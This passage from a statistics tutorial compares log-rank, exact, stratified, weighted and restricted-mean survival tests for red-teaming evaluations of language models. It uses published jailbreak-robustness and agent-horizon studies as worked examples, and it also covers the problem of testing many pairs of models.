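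With 20 runs per model and four failures in total, the chi-square version declares a difference whenever all four fall on one model. For two equally robust models that happens 10.6% of the time, instead of at most 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other small numbers of failures, assuming that no two happen at the same attempt:

| Failures in total | Chi-square p-value if all fall on one model | Exact p-value | False positives of the chi-square test at 0.05 |
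|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.231 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.106 | 10.6% |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 2.0% |

The chi-square p-value is less than half the exact one in every row. The false-positive rate varies irregularly because so few outcomes are possible, and it is below 5% for five or six failures by luck.

The exact test has no power here because its p-value can't fall below 0.106. With 20 runs per model, four failures in total are too few to distinguish the models at this significance level. The chi-square version appears to distinguish them only because its false positive rate is twice the nominal rate.

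Peto and colleagues describe a compromise, the *continuity correction*, which moves the difference between observed and expected failures half a failure closer to zero before squaring. For Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3, it lowers the statistic to 2.49 and raises the p-value to 0.114, close to the exact 0.106. Peto and colleagues usually advise against the correction when researchers have assigned the groups at random, because many relabellings normally give values just short of the observed one. With four failures, the next value is far below the most extreme one, so the correction helps.

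Even with many runs, the log-rank test can be inaccurate if failures are rare or the groups are very unequal in size. Vandin, Papoutsaki and colleagues (2013) met this problem in *Accurate Computation of Survival Statistics in Genome-wide Studies* when they compared cancer patients with and without a given mutation. Most of the mutations occur in fewer than 20% of patients. The standard test ranked dozens to hundreds of probably spurious mutations above those with a known link to survival. A benchmark that compares one model on 500 prompts with another on 30 has the same imbalance.

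*More powerful logrank permutation tests for two-sample survival data* (2018) found a similar result in simulations of a test that combines several weighted log-rank statistics. With total samples of 100 or 200, the permutation version had a false-positive rate closer to the intended 5% than the chi-square version did.

A rough check, from Mantel and Joseph Fleiss, is to see how far the expected count lies from the smallest and the largest count that were possible. They ask for a distance of at least five in both directions. Llama 3.2 could have had between zero and four failures, and 1.933 is less than two away from zero, so the comparison fails the check by a wide margin. Passing it doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Since a computer can shuffle the labels 10,000 times in seconds, it's simplest to report the permutation p-value whenever failures are scarce. With that many shuffles, a p-value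 near 0.05 has a standard error of only about 0.002. (The program that Vandin and colleagues wrote for much smaller p-values assumes that no two times are equal, so it doesn't suit data in attempts or turns.)

Swapping labels is legitimate only if the two models would also have lost runs in the same way. This holds when every run goes to the same horizon, as in Topol's study, but not when one model's conversations keep hitting the context limit. A *conditional* version of the exact test covers such cases. It keeps each model's number of runs at risk at each attempt fixed and redraws only which of those runs fail. Vandin and colleagues note that medical researchers prefer it for clinical trials, where treatment can affect who drops out. It still assumes that the lost runs were no more likely to fail than the rest.

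None of this casts doubt on Topol's main result. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini had 37 failures between them, and the statistic was 24.923, which no reasonable correction would bring close to 3.84.

### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

So far we have treated the 40 runs as separate, although both models received the same 20 prompts. A *stratified* log-rank test accounts for this pairing by comparing each run only with others in its stratum, a group of comparable runs. We compute observed failures, expected failures and variances within each stratum, then add them up across strata.

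When every prompt is a stratum with one run per model, the arithmetic becomes very simple. Until the first failure there are two runs at risk, one from each model. If Llama 3.2 fails first, it has one failure against an expected one half, with a variance of one quarter. After that only one run is left, and there is nothing to compare it with. If both models fail at the same attempt, each has one failure against an expected one, with zero variance, so the prompt adds nothing. Prompts that break neither model add nothing either. With $a$ prompts on which model A failed first and $b$ on which model B did, the whole test reduces to

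$$X^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

On the General Harm prompts, $a$ is 4 and $b$ is 0, so the statistic is 4.0 and the chi-square p-value is 0.046. But the approximation is no better with four prompts than it was with four failures. The exact calculation treats each prompt as a coin toss, because equally robust models are equally likely to fail first on it. The exact p-value is the probability that all four tosses come up the same way, which is $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 would take at least six prompts, even if the same model failed first on all of them.

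The same four failures have now given six different p-values:

| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, as published | 4.338 | 0.037 |
| With continuity correction | 2.49 | 0.114 |
| Exact permutation | | 0.106 |
| Stratified by prompt | 4.0 | 0.046 |
| Stratified by prompt, with continuity correction | 2.25 | 0.134 |
| Exact, paired by prompt | | 0.125 |

An evaluator who ran all the tests could defend reporting either "significant" or "not significant", which is a good reason to name the test in advance. The exact paired test is the best choice for these data because it accounts for the shared prompts and needs no approximation. The evidence leans towards Qwen 3 but is also compatible with the two models being equally robust.

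Stratifying by prompt discards information about how much longer one model lasted than the other. With one run per model on each prompt, the test uses only which model failed first, so a prompt on which model A fails at attempt 1 and model B at attempt 2 counts as much as one on which model B does not fail until attempt 10. Running each prompt several times recovers some of this information because each stratum has more runs to compare. To draw conclusions about harmful requests in general, evaluators can then use a permutation test that swaps the two models' labels for all runs of a prompt together.

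Strata can also be broader than single prompts. Doctors stratify by hospital or stage of disease, and an evaluator could stratify by prompt category. Llama 3.2 failed on more General Harm prompts than Qwen 3 (4 against 0), both failed on one prompt about illegal activities, and Qwen 3 failed on more misinformation prompts (3 against 1). Adding the differences and variances from the three categories, again with reconstructed times, gives a statistic of about 0.45 and a p-value of about 0.50, compared with 0.48 in Topol's unstratified test on all 60 prompts. Peto and colleagues say it is a common error to believe in an effect within one stratum when there is no significant effect overall, and they point out that chance alone easily makes strata disagree. Topol's finding for General Harm is an effect of this kind. It also comes from one of nine category-level comparisons in his paper, and he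 did not adjust for their number.

### More than two models

The test extends to any number of models $K$. At each failure time, model $k$'s expected failures are still $d$ times its share of the runs at risk. This gives $K$ differences between observed and expected failures, which always add up to zero, so one of them is redundant. We put the other $K-1$ into a vector $D$ and compute

$$X^2 = D^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} D$$

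where $\Sigma$ is the table of their variances and covariances. The variances follow the earlier formula, with all other models together in the place of model B. The covariance of models $i$ and $j$ is the sum over failure times of $-d\,(n_i/n)(n_j/n)(n-d)/(n-1)$. It is negative because a failure that falls on one model can't also fall on another. If all models share one curve, the result roughly follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off is then 5.99 for three models and 15.51 for nine.

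Peto and colleagues also give a version that needs no matrices, the sum of $(O-E)^2/E$ over all groups, where $O$ and $E$ are each group's total observed and expected failures. For two groups, it never exceeds the full statistic computed without the continuity correction. In the General Harm comparison, it gives 4.277 instead of 4.338.

They apply it to 258 patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, whom they divide into three groups by the level of urea in the blood:

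| Urea in the blood | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79 | 122.06 | 0.65 |
| Medium | 81 | 74.60 | 1.09 |
| High | 53 | 16.34 | 3.24 |

The statistic is 97.99 on two degrees of freedom, which is far too large to attribute to chance. Peto and colleagues remark that when a difference is this plain, the p-value is hardly worth mentioning and it is more useful to describe the difference, for instance by plotting the three curves. Because the groups have a natural order, they recommend a test for trend, which checks for a steady rise or fall across the groups and is usually more sensitive. This test would suit a comparison of small, medium and large versions of one model.

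A significant result for $K$ models means only that they don't all share the same curve. In Topol's study, Phi-3 Mini alone would make a three-model test significant, even though Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 are indistinguishable on the full set of prompts. To find out which models differ, we have to test them in pairs, and each test has its own chance of a false positive.

### The size of the difference

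*Confirmatory prediction-driven RCTs in comparative effectiveness settings for cancer treatment* points out that the log-rank statistic, like the p-value, doesn't measure the size of a difference. The paper also warns against using the test to find out whether a treatment works better in one subgroup than in another. A single test on all four combinations of treatment and subgroup would come out significant even if the treatment helped both subgroups equally. A claim that Qwen 3's advantage is specific to General Harm likewise needs a test of whether the gap between the models changes from category to category. Neither a four-group test nor a set of separate category tests does this.

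The observed and expected counts do contain a rough estimate of size. Dividing observed by expected failures for each model, and then one result by the other, approximates the hazard ratio. Peto and colleagues illustrate this with a leukaemia trial in which 40 of 48 patients died on the drug busulphan and 50 of 54 on radiotherapy. The expected deaths were 51.95 and 38.05, so the ratios are 0.77 and 1.31, and the death rate on busulphan was about 0.6 times that on radiotherapy. The statistic, 6.50, has a p-value of about 0.01, but it takes the 0.6 to tell a doctor how much the choice matters. (The expected deaths on busulphan exceed the number of patients who took it. That is no mistake, since patients who live longer stay at risk and keep adding to the expected count.)

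The hazard ratio needs a confidence interval. In an example from *Meta‐Analysis Using Time‐to‐Event Data*, the treated group had 34 events against an expected 28, and the control group had 24 against 29.9, which gives a hazard ratio of 1.51. The logarithm of the ratio has a variance of roughly $1/28 + 1/29.9$, so its standard error is 0.26. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, which means the hazard in the treated group could be anywhere from slightly lower than in the control group to two and a half times as high.

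The method gives no estimate for Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 because it would require dividing by zero. Llama 3.2's ratio is 4/1.933, or 2.07, but Qwen 3's is zero because it never failed. The failure rates are more informative. Exact 95% intervals for the share of such prompts that would break each model within ten attempts run from about 6% to 44% for Llama 3.2 and from 0% to 17% for Qwen 3.

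## When hazards change over time or survival curves cross

The hazard ratio from the leukaemia trial, about 0.6, is one number for the whole follow-up. It describes the trial well only if the death rate on busulphan stayed at about 0.6 times the rate on radiotherapy throughout. This assumption is called *proportional hazards*. The hazards may rise or fall, as long as their ratio stays the same. For example, if one model's hazard falls from 8% at the first attempt to 2% at the tenth, while another's falls from 4% to 1% and is always half the first model's, their hazards are proportional, with a ratio of two.

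The log-rank test doesn't need this assumption to keep false positives at 5%, because two models that share one survival curve have a hazard ratio of one at every attempt anyway. It needs the assumption for power. Suppose $\theta(t)$ is the logarithm of the hazard ratio at attempt $t$. If the difference is small, model A's failures exceed the expected number by about $\theta(t)V(t)$ on average, where $V(t)$ is the variance at that attempt. A test that multiplies each difference by a weight $w(t)$ before adding them up then has a signal-to-noise ratio of

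$$\frac{\sum w(t)\,\theta(t)\,V(t)}{\sqrt{\sum w(t)^2\,V(t)}}$$

This is largest when the weights are proportional to $\theta(t)$. Under proportional hazards $\theta(t)$ is constant, so the best weights are equal, which gives the ordinary log-rank test. Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) state in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* that no other test based on the order of the failures is more powerful in that case. If the hazard ratio changes over time, unequal weights would give more power, but the evaluator would have to know in advance how it changes to choose them.

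### Thirty early failures against thirty late ones

Suppose two models have 100 runs each, with a horizon of ten turns. Model A has 30 failures, all at turn 1, and Model B has 30, all at turn 9.

| Turn | A at risk | B at risk | A's failures | Expected for A | Difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 15 | +15 | 6.41 |
| 9 | 70 | 100 | 0 | 12.35 | −12.35 | 6.02 |
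| Total | | | 30 | 27.35 | +2.65 | 12.43 |

The statistic is $2.65^2/12.43$, or about 0.56, and the p-value is about 0.45. Model A's surplus at turn 1 and its deficit at turn 9 almost cancel. (With 60 failures per model the same pattern gave a p-value of 0.002, because model A then had so few runs left at turn 9 that its deficit was much smaller than its surplus.)

The result also depends heavily on how many turns the evaluators run. If they had stopped after eight, model A would have had 30 failures and model B none, and the statistic would have been 35.

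The *restricted mean survival time* (RMST) is the average time without failure up to the horizon, which equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. Model A's curve is 1 for the first turn and 0.7 for the next nine, so its RMST is $1 + 9 \times 0.7 = 7.3$ turns. Model B's curve stays at 1 for nine turns before dropping to 0.7 for the last, which gives $9 + 0.7 = 9.7$ turns. The difference of 2.4 turns has a standard error of 0.41, so the 95% interval is 1.6 to 3.2 turns and the p-value is below 0.000001.

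When no run is lost, RMST is the average time with every unfinished run entered as 10. That average is a bad estimate of the time to failure, but it correctly measures how many of the first ten turns a model gets through on average. RMST also makes pairing easy, because evaluators can take the difference between the two models on each prompt and average those differences.

RMST can also miss a difference between models. Suppose model C fails on 20 of 100 runs at turn 1, and model D fails on 60 of 100 at turn 7. The curves cross at turn 7, and both models have an RMST of 8.2 turns, although D fails three times as often. The log-rank test does detect a difference, with a statistic of 19.2.

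### The alternatives and what they cost

In the table, $H$ is the horizon, $x$ is 1 for model A and 0 for model B, and $S(t)$ without a subscript is the survival curve of both models combined.

| Method | Formula | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMST difference | $\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \left[S_B(t)-S_A(t)\right]$ | None about the shape of the hazards | Depends on the horizon; early and late gaps can cancel |
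| Weighted log-rank test | $Z = \sum w(d_A-E) \big/ \sqrt{\sum w^2V}$ | Good power only if the weights fit the timing of the difference | No estimate of size; can favour the model with the lower curve |
| MaxCombo | Largest $Z$ among several weightings | One of the weightings fits | As above, plus some lost power under proportional hazards |
| Cox regression | $h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$ | Constant hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ | If the ratio varies, the estimate is an average that is hard to interpret |
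| Discrete-time hazard regression | $\log\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x$ | Constant odds ratio $e^{\beta}$, unless the analyst adds a term for change | More parameters to estimate from the same failures |

The usual weights for the log-rank test are the *Fleming-Harrington* family, $w(t) = S(t-1)^{\rho}\,(1-S(t-1))^{\gamma}$, where $S(t-1)$ is the combined survival curve just before attempt $t$. Setting $(\rho, \gamma)$ to (0, 0) gives the ordinary test, while (1, 0) emphasises early failures and (0, 1) emphasises late ones.

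In the example with models A and B, the combined curve stands at 1 before turn 1 and at 0.85 before turn 9. The early-weighted test gives a p-value of 0.17. The late-weighted test gives turn 1 a weight of $1 - 1 = 0$, so none of model A's 30 failures count. Because model A has no failures at turn 9, the test favours it with a p-value of about 0.0000005, even though its survival curve is never above model B's. In medical data recorded in days, a zero weight at the first event time usually discards one or two deaths, but in a test with ten attempts it can discard most of the failures.

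MaxCombo takes the largest of several weighted statistics and computes the p-value from their joint distribution, so that picking the largest doesn't inflate false positives. In the example, the late-weighted statistic is the largest, so MaxCombo also favours model A. MaxCombo is a family of tests. *A two-step approach for analyzing time to event data under non-proportional hazards* (2024) mentions one version with two weightings and another with four, so a plan has to list the weights.

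Cox regression estimates only the hazard ratio and leaves the baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ unspecified. For models A and B, the shortcut estimate of this ratio from observed and expected failures is about 1.2, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.0, but the real ratio is infinite at turn 1 and zero at turn 9. Klinglmüller and colleagues point out that when hazards change over time, the estimate depends on how long the study follows its subjects (here, the horizon).

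Discrete-time regression is better suited to data counted in attempts or turns. The analyst makes one row for every turn at which a run was at risk, marks whether the run failed on that turn, and fits an ordinary logistic regression. This gives 730 rows for model A and 970 for model B in the example. Bogdanov and colleagues used this method for the marshmallow test, with a separate $\alpha_t$ for each step.

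They also report an overall RMST of 16.47 steps out of 20, which shows why papers need to state how they count time. By their figures, 82.4% of episodes had no failure. At 20 steps each, those episodes alone would contribute 16.48 steps to the mean, which is more than the reported total. The reported value makes sense if they numbered the steps from 0 to 19 and measured the area under the survival curve up to 19.

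Analysts usually check for proportional hazards with *Schoenfeld residuals*, which compare each run that fails with the average of the runs at risk. If we code model A as 1 and model B as 0 and start from equal hazards, the failures at turn 1 have residuals of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and those at turn 9 have residuals of $0 - 0.41 = -0.41$. The Grambsch-Therneau test checks whether such residuals change with time.

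A large p-value from this check is only weak evidence that hazards are proportional. Zhang, Greene and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Considerations for Evaluating Treatment Effect under Various Non-proportional Hazard Scenarios*, reconstructed the data of a leukaemia trial with 326 patients, in which the survival curves clearly separate only after about 13 months. The Grambsch-Therneau test gave a p-value of 0.50 for that trial, and a related test gave 0.35. The paper also defines the residuals for data without ties, but failure times counted in attempts or turns almost always have ties. In discrete-time regression, the analyst can instead add a term that lets $\beta$ change with $t$ and look at its size and interval.

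### The dispute over the primary analysis

Medical statisticians have argued about these tests since checkpoint inhibitors were introduced. These cancer drugs work through the immune system and often take months to show a benefit, so survival curves overlap at first and separate later, which reduces the log-rank test's power.

In *Robust Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials With Non-proportional Hazards* (2019), Roychoudhury, Anderson and colleagues, all statisticians at pharmaceutical companies, proposed MaxCombo as the primary analysis. MaxCombo combines the ordinary log-rank test with versions that give more weight to early, middle or late failures. In the simulations they cite, it has 3 to 4 percentage points less power than the log-rank test when hazards are proportional, but more power when the effect is delayed or the curves cross. They stress that regulators had not endorsed the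 proposal.

Freidlin and Korn (2019) asked in *Methods for Accommodating Nonproportional Hazards in Clinical Trials* whether such methods were ready for that role. Roychoudhury and colleagues simulated an extreme scenario adapted from Freidlin and Korn's work. Treated patients die at 16 times the control rate for the first 1.2 months and at 0.76 times the control rate afterwards. About a third of them are dead after 1.2 months, compared with 2% or 3% of the controls, and their survival stays below that of the controls for the full five years. MaxCombo still rejected the null hypothesis in 48.9% of simulated trials.

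Roychoudhury and colleagues answer that a safety committee would stop such a trial early, and that milder weights, with exponents of 0.5 instead of 1, reduce the figure to 1.8%. The first answer is reasonable for medicine but doesn't apply to language models, because nobody stops an evaluation when a model fails too often at the first attempt. Many models often fail then. On misinformation prompts, Phi-3 Mini's median time to failure was one attempt. Milder weights don't fully solve the problem, since any positive $\gamma$ still gives the first attempt zero weight in the late-weighted component.

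Dominic Magirr and Carl-Fredrik Burman proposed a *modestly weighted* log-rank test that avoids the problem. Its weight is $1/\max\{S(t-1), S(t^*)\}$, which starts at 1 and rises until a time $t^*$ fixed in advance, so early failures always count. Klinglmüller and colleagues explain that this test and its special case, the ordinary log-rank test, both limit false claims of benefit even when the treated group's survival is worse throughout. For models A and B, the modestly weighted test weights turn 9 by $1/0.85$, or 1.18, and gives a p-value of 0.90. This result doesn't support a false claim for model A, but it doesn't reveal model B's advantage either.

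*Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards* (2023) confirms that tests that give early events zero weight, and combinations that include such tests, can produce too many false positives of this kind. It accepts zero early weights when patients in both groups receive identical treatment at first, for example while a laboratory makes a personalised vaccine. *Robust modestly weighted log-rank tests* (2024) suggests using the larger of the ordinary log-rank statistic and one modestly weighted statistic as a compromise.

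The choice of method isn't settled. Klinglmüller and colleagues conclude from their simulations that there is a trade-off between power and interpretability. Weighted tests usually detect more but don't give an easily interpreted effect size, while RMST gives a clear effect size but had less power in most scenarios. Zhang and colleagues simulated trials with 500 patients per group in which early harm and later benefit cancel. The log-rank and RMST tests detected a difference about 5% of the time, as they would if there were none, while MaxCombo's power approached 100% as the opposing effects grew. MaxCombo correctly detected that the curves differ, but neither treatment was better overall, so whether its result counts as a success depends on the question being asked.

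The RMST difference seems to be the better primary analysis for most comparisons of models. Evaluators can give all runs the same horizon, which rarely happens in clinical trials, and readers can understand "2.4 more turns without failure" without knowing what a hazard is. The log-rank test is better if there is good reason to expect proportional hazards. In both cases, the survival curves should appear next to the result, because models C and D would otherwise look identical.

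### Choosing the test after seeing the curves

An evaluator who sees the curves for models A and B before choosing a method can report no difference by using the standard log-rank test, favor model A by giving late failures more weight, or favor model B by comparing restricted mean survival time (RMST). None of the three p-values is adjusted for that choice.

The survival curves of two equally robust models will also differ by chance, sometimes early and sometimes late. If every run eventually fails and few failures are tied, the early-weighted and late-weighted statistics have a correlation of 0.5 under the null hypothesis. Someone who always reports the smaller of the two p-values will then declare a false difference about 9% of the time instead of 5%. Adding an RMST test and reporting the smallest of the three p-values raises the rate further.

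Choosing a test after checking for proportional hazards has the same flaw, because the check uses the same data. Royston and Parmar (2014) avoid this in *An approach to trial design and analysis* by combining the log-rank test and the Grambsch-Therneau test into one joint test, so the p-value covers both a difference in hazards and a change in that difference. MaxCombo also avoids the flaw, as long as the evaluator fixes the list of weights beforehand.

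### Easy prompts, hard prompts and "vulnerability windows"

Hazards can appear to change when nothing about the model does. Suppose half the prompts break model A with probability 0.5 at every attempt and the other half with probability 0.02. The pooled hazard at the first attempt is the average, 0.26. By the fifth attempt most of the easily broken prompts have failed and left the group at risk, so the pooled hazard is much lower:

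$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5^4 + 0.02 \times 0.98^4}{0.5^4 + 0.98^4} \approx 0.05$$

Now add a model B that is half as likely to fail on every prompt, with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01.

| Attempt | Easily broken prompts among A's runs at risk | A's pooled hazard | B's pooled hazard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.260 | 0.130 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.182 | 0.113 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 21% | 0.119 | 0.098 | 1.2 |
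| 5 | 6% | 0.050 | 0.069 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.021 | 0.028 | 0.7 |

Within each prompt, the hazard ratio is exactly 2 at every attempt, but the pooled ratio falls below 1 from the fourth attempt on. Model B then appears weaker only because it still has easily broken prompts left to fail on. A late-weighted test on such data would tend to favour the wrong model. Comparing runs within each prompt removes the problem, which is another reason to stratify by prompt.

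Topol found a falling hazard for Phi-3 Mini. He sees spikes in attempts 1 to 6, calls them a "vulnerability window" in which the safety guardrails weaken, and suggests resetting the context during it. This could be right only if the model remembered its earlier attempts. He doesn't say outright that each repetition starts a new conversation, but he probably means that, since he contrasts his method with multi-turn conversations.

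If each attempt starts in a new context, guardrails can't weaken from one attempt to the next, and resetting the context would do nothing. A mix of prompts with different but constant hazards is enough to explain the fall in the overall hazard. Phi-3 Mini's survival curve stands at 0.57 after five attempts and 0.48 after ten. Both figures match a set in which 36% of prompts fail with probability 0.5 per attempt and 64% with probability 0.028. These values are not estimates, because many other mixes would fit as well.

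If the attempts did share one conversation, the earlier refusals could influence the later answers, and the summary figures couldn't separate this influence from the effect of the mix of prompts. Evaluators can separate them by making all ten attempts on every prompt, including those on which the model has already failed, so that no prompt drops out. If the attempts are independent, the share of harmful answers at the tenth attempt should then equal the share at the first, apart from chance.

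A rapidly falling hazard means that failures come early, and 26 of Phi-3 Mini's 31 failures came within the first five attempts. This is evidence against Topol's further suggestion that a model with such a hazard may suit brief, monitored interactions.

### What repeated runs add

The same confusion affects a well-known measure of AI agents. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, plots an agent's success rate on tasks against the time people need to complete them. The agent's *time horizon* (unrelated to the horizon of an evaluation) is the human completion time at which its success rate is 50%. Several writers, including the philosopher Toby Ord, have treated this plot as a survival curve and concluded that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on.

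Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the plot can't support this conclusion. He assumes that an agent completes a task of human length $t$ with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $Z$ is the difficulty of the particular task for its length. The exponent $k$ describes the hazard within a task: constant if $k = 1$, rising if it is larger and falling if it is smaller. The curve that METR fits has the form

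$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon. Zhao proves that a suitable spread of difficulties can produce this curve for every $k$ from $\beta$ upwards. If $\beta$ is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising, and the curve would be the same to the last decimal. Only a $\beta$ above 1 settles the direction, and then the hazard must rise.

Running each task twice provides the missing information. Both runs succeed with probability $e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}$, which is the probability that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The curve for both runs succeeding is therefore the single-run curve shifted by a factor that depends only on $k$. With $\beta = 0.8$, at the task length where single runs succeed half the time, both runs succeed on 33% of tasks if $k$ is 0.8, 36% if $k$ is 1 and 43% if $k$ is 2.

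Zhao applied this to METR's public data by estimating $1/k$, which is above 1 if the hazard falls. No model had a 95% interval entirely above 1. For the five most capable models in the older release, every interval from runs launched at different times lay below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. In the newer release, the intervals lay below 1 for three of the five models he could check this way. When he used only tasks that people had been timed on, this was true for none of ten models.

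These results rest on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent, the spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and a long task must behave like a short one continued for longer. Correlated runs would create a spurious rise in the hazard. Zhao also reports many intervals without correcting for multiple comparisons. His negative result is much firmer than the suggestion of a rising hazard because it follows from algebra.

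Safety evaluators can use repeated runs in a similar way. In the mix of prompts with failure probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, two separate first attempts on the same prompt both fail 12.5% of the time. If all prompts had the same probability, 0.26, both would fail only 6.8% of the time. Running a few hundred prompts twice would usually reveal differences this large, and evaluators would then expect the pooled hazard to fall.

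### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

To measure how much a conversation shifts, Li and colleagues convert each user message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They define *drift* as one minus the cosine similarity of two consecutive messages, so similar messages score near zero. *Cumulative drift* is the sum of these distances up to the current turn. They find that an abrupt jump between messages sharply raises the hazard, with a hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o, but cumulative drift lowers it. They conclude that models adapt to a shifting conversation.

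A conversation can only accumulate drift while it survives. If each message after the first adds 0.5, a conversation that fails at turn 2 ends with a total of 0.5 and one that reaches turn 8 ends with 3.5. Total drift therefore rises with survival even if drift has no effect on failure. Mistaking this correlation for an effect of drift is called *immortal time bias* in epidemiology.

Whether the mistake occurs depends on the statistical model. Li and colleagues' Cox regression avoids it by using the drift up to turn $t$ and comparing conversations that have all reached turn $t$. Their *accelerated failure time* models predict the logarithm of the time to failure from one set of values per conversation, including "conversation-level summaries" of drift. Unless those summaries stop at a turn fixed in advance, which the paper doesn't mention, they contain information about when the conversation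 failed.

Li and colleagues reply that the two kinds of model agree. Cumulative drift lowers the hazard in the Cox regression and lengthens survival by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 in the accelerated models, so they consider the effect "not a statistical artifact". The accelerated models don't assume proportional hazards, so their agreement would help if that assumption were in doubt, but cumulative drift passed Li and colleagues' own check of it, with p-values of 0.156 and 0.089. The accelerated models are also more vulnerable than the Cox regression to the problem of survival time, so their agreement adds little.

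The Cox result is better evidence, but the mix of easy and hard questions can explain it too. Suppose 100 fragile and 100 robust questions get an abrupt first challenge, which breaks 80 of the fragile and 10 of the robust ones. An identical set gets a mild challenge, which breaks 20 fragile and 2 robust ones. At the next turn, every surviving conversation gets the same message, which breaks 40% of the fragile and 5% of the robust ones. The hazard at that turn is 11% after the abrupt challenge and 21% after the mild one. More past drift goes with a lower hazard because the abrupt challenge removed most of the fragile questions, not because any model adapted. The regression's adjustment for subject and difficulty level would remove only part of this effect.

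Another passage in the paper seems to contradict the claim that drift protects against failure. It describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as "high-risk", with a median survival of 4.2 turns compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If the claim were true, that quarter should last longest. The description is probably a mistake, because the accompanying table gives different medians for each statistical model, which suggests that Li and colleagues grouped conversations by predicted risk rather than by cumulative drift.

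An experiment could settle the question with fairly little effort. The follow-up messages are eight fixed templates, some with a wrong answer filled in, so an evaluator can calculate how much drift a given order of messages will produce before the conversation starts. The evaluator could randomly assign orders with high and low early drift to the same questions, then compare all conversations from the first turn on, including those that fail immediately. This comparison would measure the effect of drift, because the drift assigned to a conversation would not depend on how long it survived.

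## How testing many pairs produces false differences

A cut-off of 0.05 limits the chance of a false positive to 5% when an evaluator compares two models once. But $K$ models form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 3 for three models, 6 for four, and 36 for the nine models that Li and colleagues studied. If all the models are equally robust, every pair is another chance to declare a difference that doesn't exist.

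The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in a *family of tests*, the set of tests over which we want to control errors together. If $m$ tests were independent and all their null hypotheses were true, each would avoid a false positive with probability 0.95, and the family-wise error rate would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^m$$

For 36 tests this is 84%. Comparisons between pairs of models aren't independent, however, and the true rate is lower.

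### Pairs that share a model

Suppose model A fails early on a few prompts by chance. Those failures will make it look weak against models B, C and D, so false positives tend to come in groups.

We can calculate how closely two such comparisons are related. Let the chance variation in each model's score have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two models' scores have correlation $\rho$ because the models answer the same prompts. Then

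$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(A-B,\;A-C) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

The covariance is half the variance, so the two differences have a correlation of 1/2, whatever the value of $\rho$. Two differences with no model in common, such as A–B and C–D, have a correlation of zero.

If all scores are equally precise, at least one pair differs significantly exactly when the highest and lowest scores do. We therefore need only the distribution of the gap between those two, which statisticians call the *studentized range* when they measure it in standard errors of a single score. The course notes *Means Separation (Multiple Comparisons)* give the 5% cut-off for two groups as 2.77, which is $1.96 \times \sqrt{2}$. For $K$ equal models, the gap exceeds 2.77 with probability

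$$1 - K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\left[\Phi(z+2.77)-\Phi(z)\right]^{K-1}dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. For each position $z$ of the lowest score, the bracket is the probability that another model's score lies no more than 2.77 above it.

| Models | Pairs | Family-wise error rate if the tests were independent | Family-wise error rate for equal models |
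|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 26% | 20% |
| 5 | 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 6 | 15 | 54% | 37% |
| 9 | 36 | 84% | 57% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 63% |

The correlation concentrates false positives in fewer studies without changing their average number, which for nine equal models is 36 × 0.05, or 1.8. When a study of nine equal models has any false positives, it has about three on average, often because one model looks worse than several others by chance.

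Even when one model really is different, comparisons among the others can produce false differences. The course notes consider ten groups, of which one differs and nine are equal. They use the independence formula to put an upper bound of 84% on the probability of at least one false difference among the nine. The studentized range gives 57%.

### A simulation and a real ranking

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports 2,000 simulations in which four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction gave a family-wise error rate of 0.192; it would be 0.265 if the tests were independent. The standard error is 0.009, so 0.192 is consistent with the 20% in the table. The simplest correction, dividing the cut-off by the number of tests, lowered the rate to 0.042.

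He attributes part of the gap between 0.192 and 0.265 to the correlation of 0.5 that he built into the models' scores. The algebra above suggests that this correlation is irrelevant, because the effect of the shared questions cancels out of each difference. The comparisons would be just as correlated if the models' scores were uncorrelated.

He then compared six real models with about seven billion parameters each on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 14 subjects. He chose models with similar accuracy so that their ranking would be uncertain. The best, Mistral-7B-v0.1, answered 29.1% of the questions correctly, and the worst, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, answered 23.8%. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly at the 0.05 level before correction and 3 did afterwards.

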